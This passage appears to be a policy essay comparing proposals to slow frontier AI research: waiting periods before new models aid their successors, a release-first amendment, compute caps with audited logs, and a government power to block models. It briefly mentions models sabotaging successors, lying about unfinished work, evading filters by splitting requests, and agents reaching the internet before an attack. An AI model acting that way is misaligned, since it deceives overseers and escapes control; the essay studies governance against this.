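| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

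Lifland gives the first two estimates in each row, and Gould and Bostock give the third. Their estimates broadly agree, but they used the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which the post calls generous. The delay would be shorter if developers could avoid the rule for minor upgrades. The figures are also medians of wide distributions, and such models can be sensitive to their assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changes the assumption about how quickly AI gets better at telling whether good test results reflect real progress. This moves the forecast arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated delays may still be more reliable than the dates, since an error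 that affects the forecast both with and without a wait partly cancels out.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the post describes this estimate as slightly too low.

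Both could be right. The training run starts six weeks late, but researchers keep improving their methods, so it should have better ones than it would have had in November. The pause also gave Anthropic time to move staff to security work, and Amodei says the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

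### Releasing the model first

Patel would amend Amodei's rule so that the public has the model during the wait. No model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The amendment would put into law Patel's view that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to help build its successor. A developer could take as long as it liked to add safeguards before release, but the 90 days would start only at release.

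Millions of users would try things that the company's testers hadn't thought of. They would find ways round the filters, catch the model lying about work it hadn't done, and learn which jobs it could do. Governments could examine for themselves the kind of model that was doing the research, instead of relying on the company's account. The leading developer could no longer keep its research model to itself, although it could still hold back better models that it was only testing.

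Public use would reveal much less about sabotage. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, shares AdamYedidia's doubts on this point and considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. The public version might also differ from the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse frontier AI research, to stop foreign rivals from catching up during the wait. Nobody outside the company would then be testing the model on the task it was about to do.

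Such refusals would be hard to get right. Much AI research is ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to stop a rival might also block university researchers. A rival would get past a looser filter by splitting its work into innocent-looking requests. Rivals could also train their own models on the public version's answers.

The amendment could also make misuse more likely. A company that delays a release already loses sales. Under Patel's rule it would also delay its own research, which would give it a stronger reason to declare its safeguards finished. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Patel's rule would have barred the company from using those models to build better ones during the pause. Patel wants delayed releases to hold back companies' research, but the rule would be safer if someone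 other than the company tested the safeguards before release.

A company could also comply by releasing the model at such a high price, or with such tight limits, that hardly anyone used it. Requiring a minimum number of users, or a minimum share of computing power for customers, would make this harder.

### Capping computing power for research

A cap limits how much computing power goes into research, whichever model does the work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. In its illustration, a company that has not slowed down uses 64% for this research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, the company would move most of the computing power this frees up to customers and safety work.

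The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. That is much longer than either waiting period would, partly because a cap cuts experiments from the first day, while a wait does little until new models greatly speed up research. Tadepalli also favours restricting research compute, arguing that compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waits or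 slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later.

A cap on the share of computing power used for research weakens as the total grows. A company that lowers that share from 64% to 15% initially cuts its research compute by about three quarters. If its total compute then grows by 180% a year, the rate ronbodkin assumes, research compute returns to its old level after about 17 months.

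A regulator could instead limit how fast compute grows. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if compute grows at half the rate, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length had been doubling every six months, it would double every 12. But the model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone, and many people who worry about recursive self-improvement expect that it can.

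Companies could also cheat by labeling capability research as safety work, or by running it on outside computers that don't appear in the log. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

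Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking extra computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. These results seem to count against capping capability research, though the model can't show what a delay of many years would achieve because it sets a deadline for every capability in advance.

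### A government power to block

Waiting periods and caps apply automatically, so nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. But a fixed waiting period ends on schedule even if testers have found something alarming. Amodei's plan therefore needs its other element, a government power to block public releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. Amodei would also have the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Deutscher reports that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

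Procedural limits matter because a government could abuse or mishandle the power to block a model, and the White House already keeps its framework for evaluating models secret. A fair process would probably require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. It would also need a rule on whether the company can keep using the model during an appeal. If it can, a justified block might take effect too late, but otherwise the company might lose its lead before a court overturned an unjustified block.

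Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because people know so little about how to assess these risks. The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps to thresholds that depend on improvements in safety. An auditor and a company can probably agree more easily on how many chips ran a job than on whether a model would sabotage its successor.

A waiting period would give officials time to use the power to block. An agency that took twelve weeks, as METR did to review Anthropic's August risk report, would finish shortly before a 90-day wait ended but ten weeks after a 14-day one. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz. Under such a law, California could still pass the bill its legislators introduced in December, which combines a waiting period with a cap.

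### New models and forbidden work

To stop companies from avoiding the wait through a series of small upgrades, annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. Models below a minimum capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

The work that a new model is barred from doing is harder to define. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, AI makes calculations on chips more efficient or writes code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other, AI builds its own successor without human involvement. Lorica asks whether it counts when a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or when an agent runs experiments and selects the best results. Dean and Larsen's definition covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This leaves less room for evasion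 but would also cover some safety research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually more useful too.

Even a clear rule is easy to break on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs audited records of how computing power is used, even a rule that doesn't mention computing power, such as a delay to internal deployment. Embedded evaluators could compare those records with what staff and agents were doing.

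A waiting period need not delay safety research much. Under Anthropic's version, safety and security teams get the best model two weeks before capability researchers, and a 90-day wait would extend this head start to three months. The exemption for these teams should cover more than testing, because a rule that allowed only safety tests could stop engineers from using a new model to find holes in the company's own security.

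### Competition with China

Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China did not slow down at all, a 60- to 90-day waiting period that delayed American AI by 3.5 to 5 months would leave one to 8.5 months of that lead. A compute cap that caused a one-year delay would eliminate the lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips mean more researchers as well as more experiments, so the United States could tolerate losing a few months. Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. If four American companies split nine units of computing power equally, each would have 2.25, still more than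 China's one.

A compute cap on American companies alone could reverse this advantage while the cap lasted. With a 15% cap, each of those four companies would have about 0.34 units for capability research, while a Chinese project that spent 64% of its pooled unit on the same work would have 0.64. A waiting period avoids this problem because it lets a company use all its chips with older models.

Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This effect is probably real while China is behind, but it would fade as China caught up.

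### Are these measures too weak?

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would gain far less time than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation for the 14-day version. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic can't stop, six waits add 84 days, assuming research stops during each one. If research continues with the previous model, and each generation doubles the speed of research, the six waits add only 42 days.

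Häggström also objects on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this position as a belief that good practice and moderate caution will reduce the risk enough, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

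The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Anyone who shares that view of the risk should consider all these measures too weak on their own. Larsen and Dean say the same about the year their cap might gain, and they would use that year to set up something more durable. For someone closer to Amodei's view, the length of the delay matters less than whether testers can find a model's faults before it starts work on its successor. Fourteen days may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet about eight weeks before the company linked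 them to the attack on Hugging Face. Ninety days would have covered that period, but a longer wait helps only if staff act on the warnings they get.
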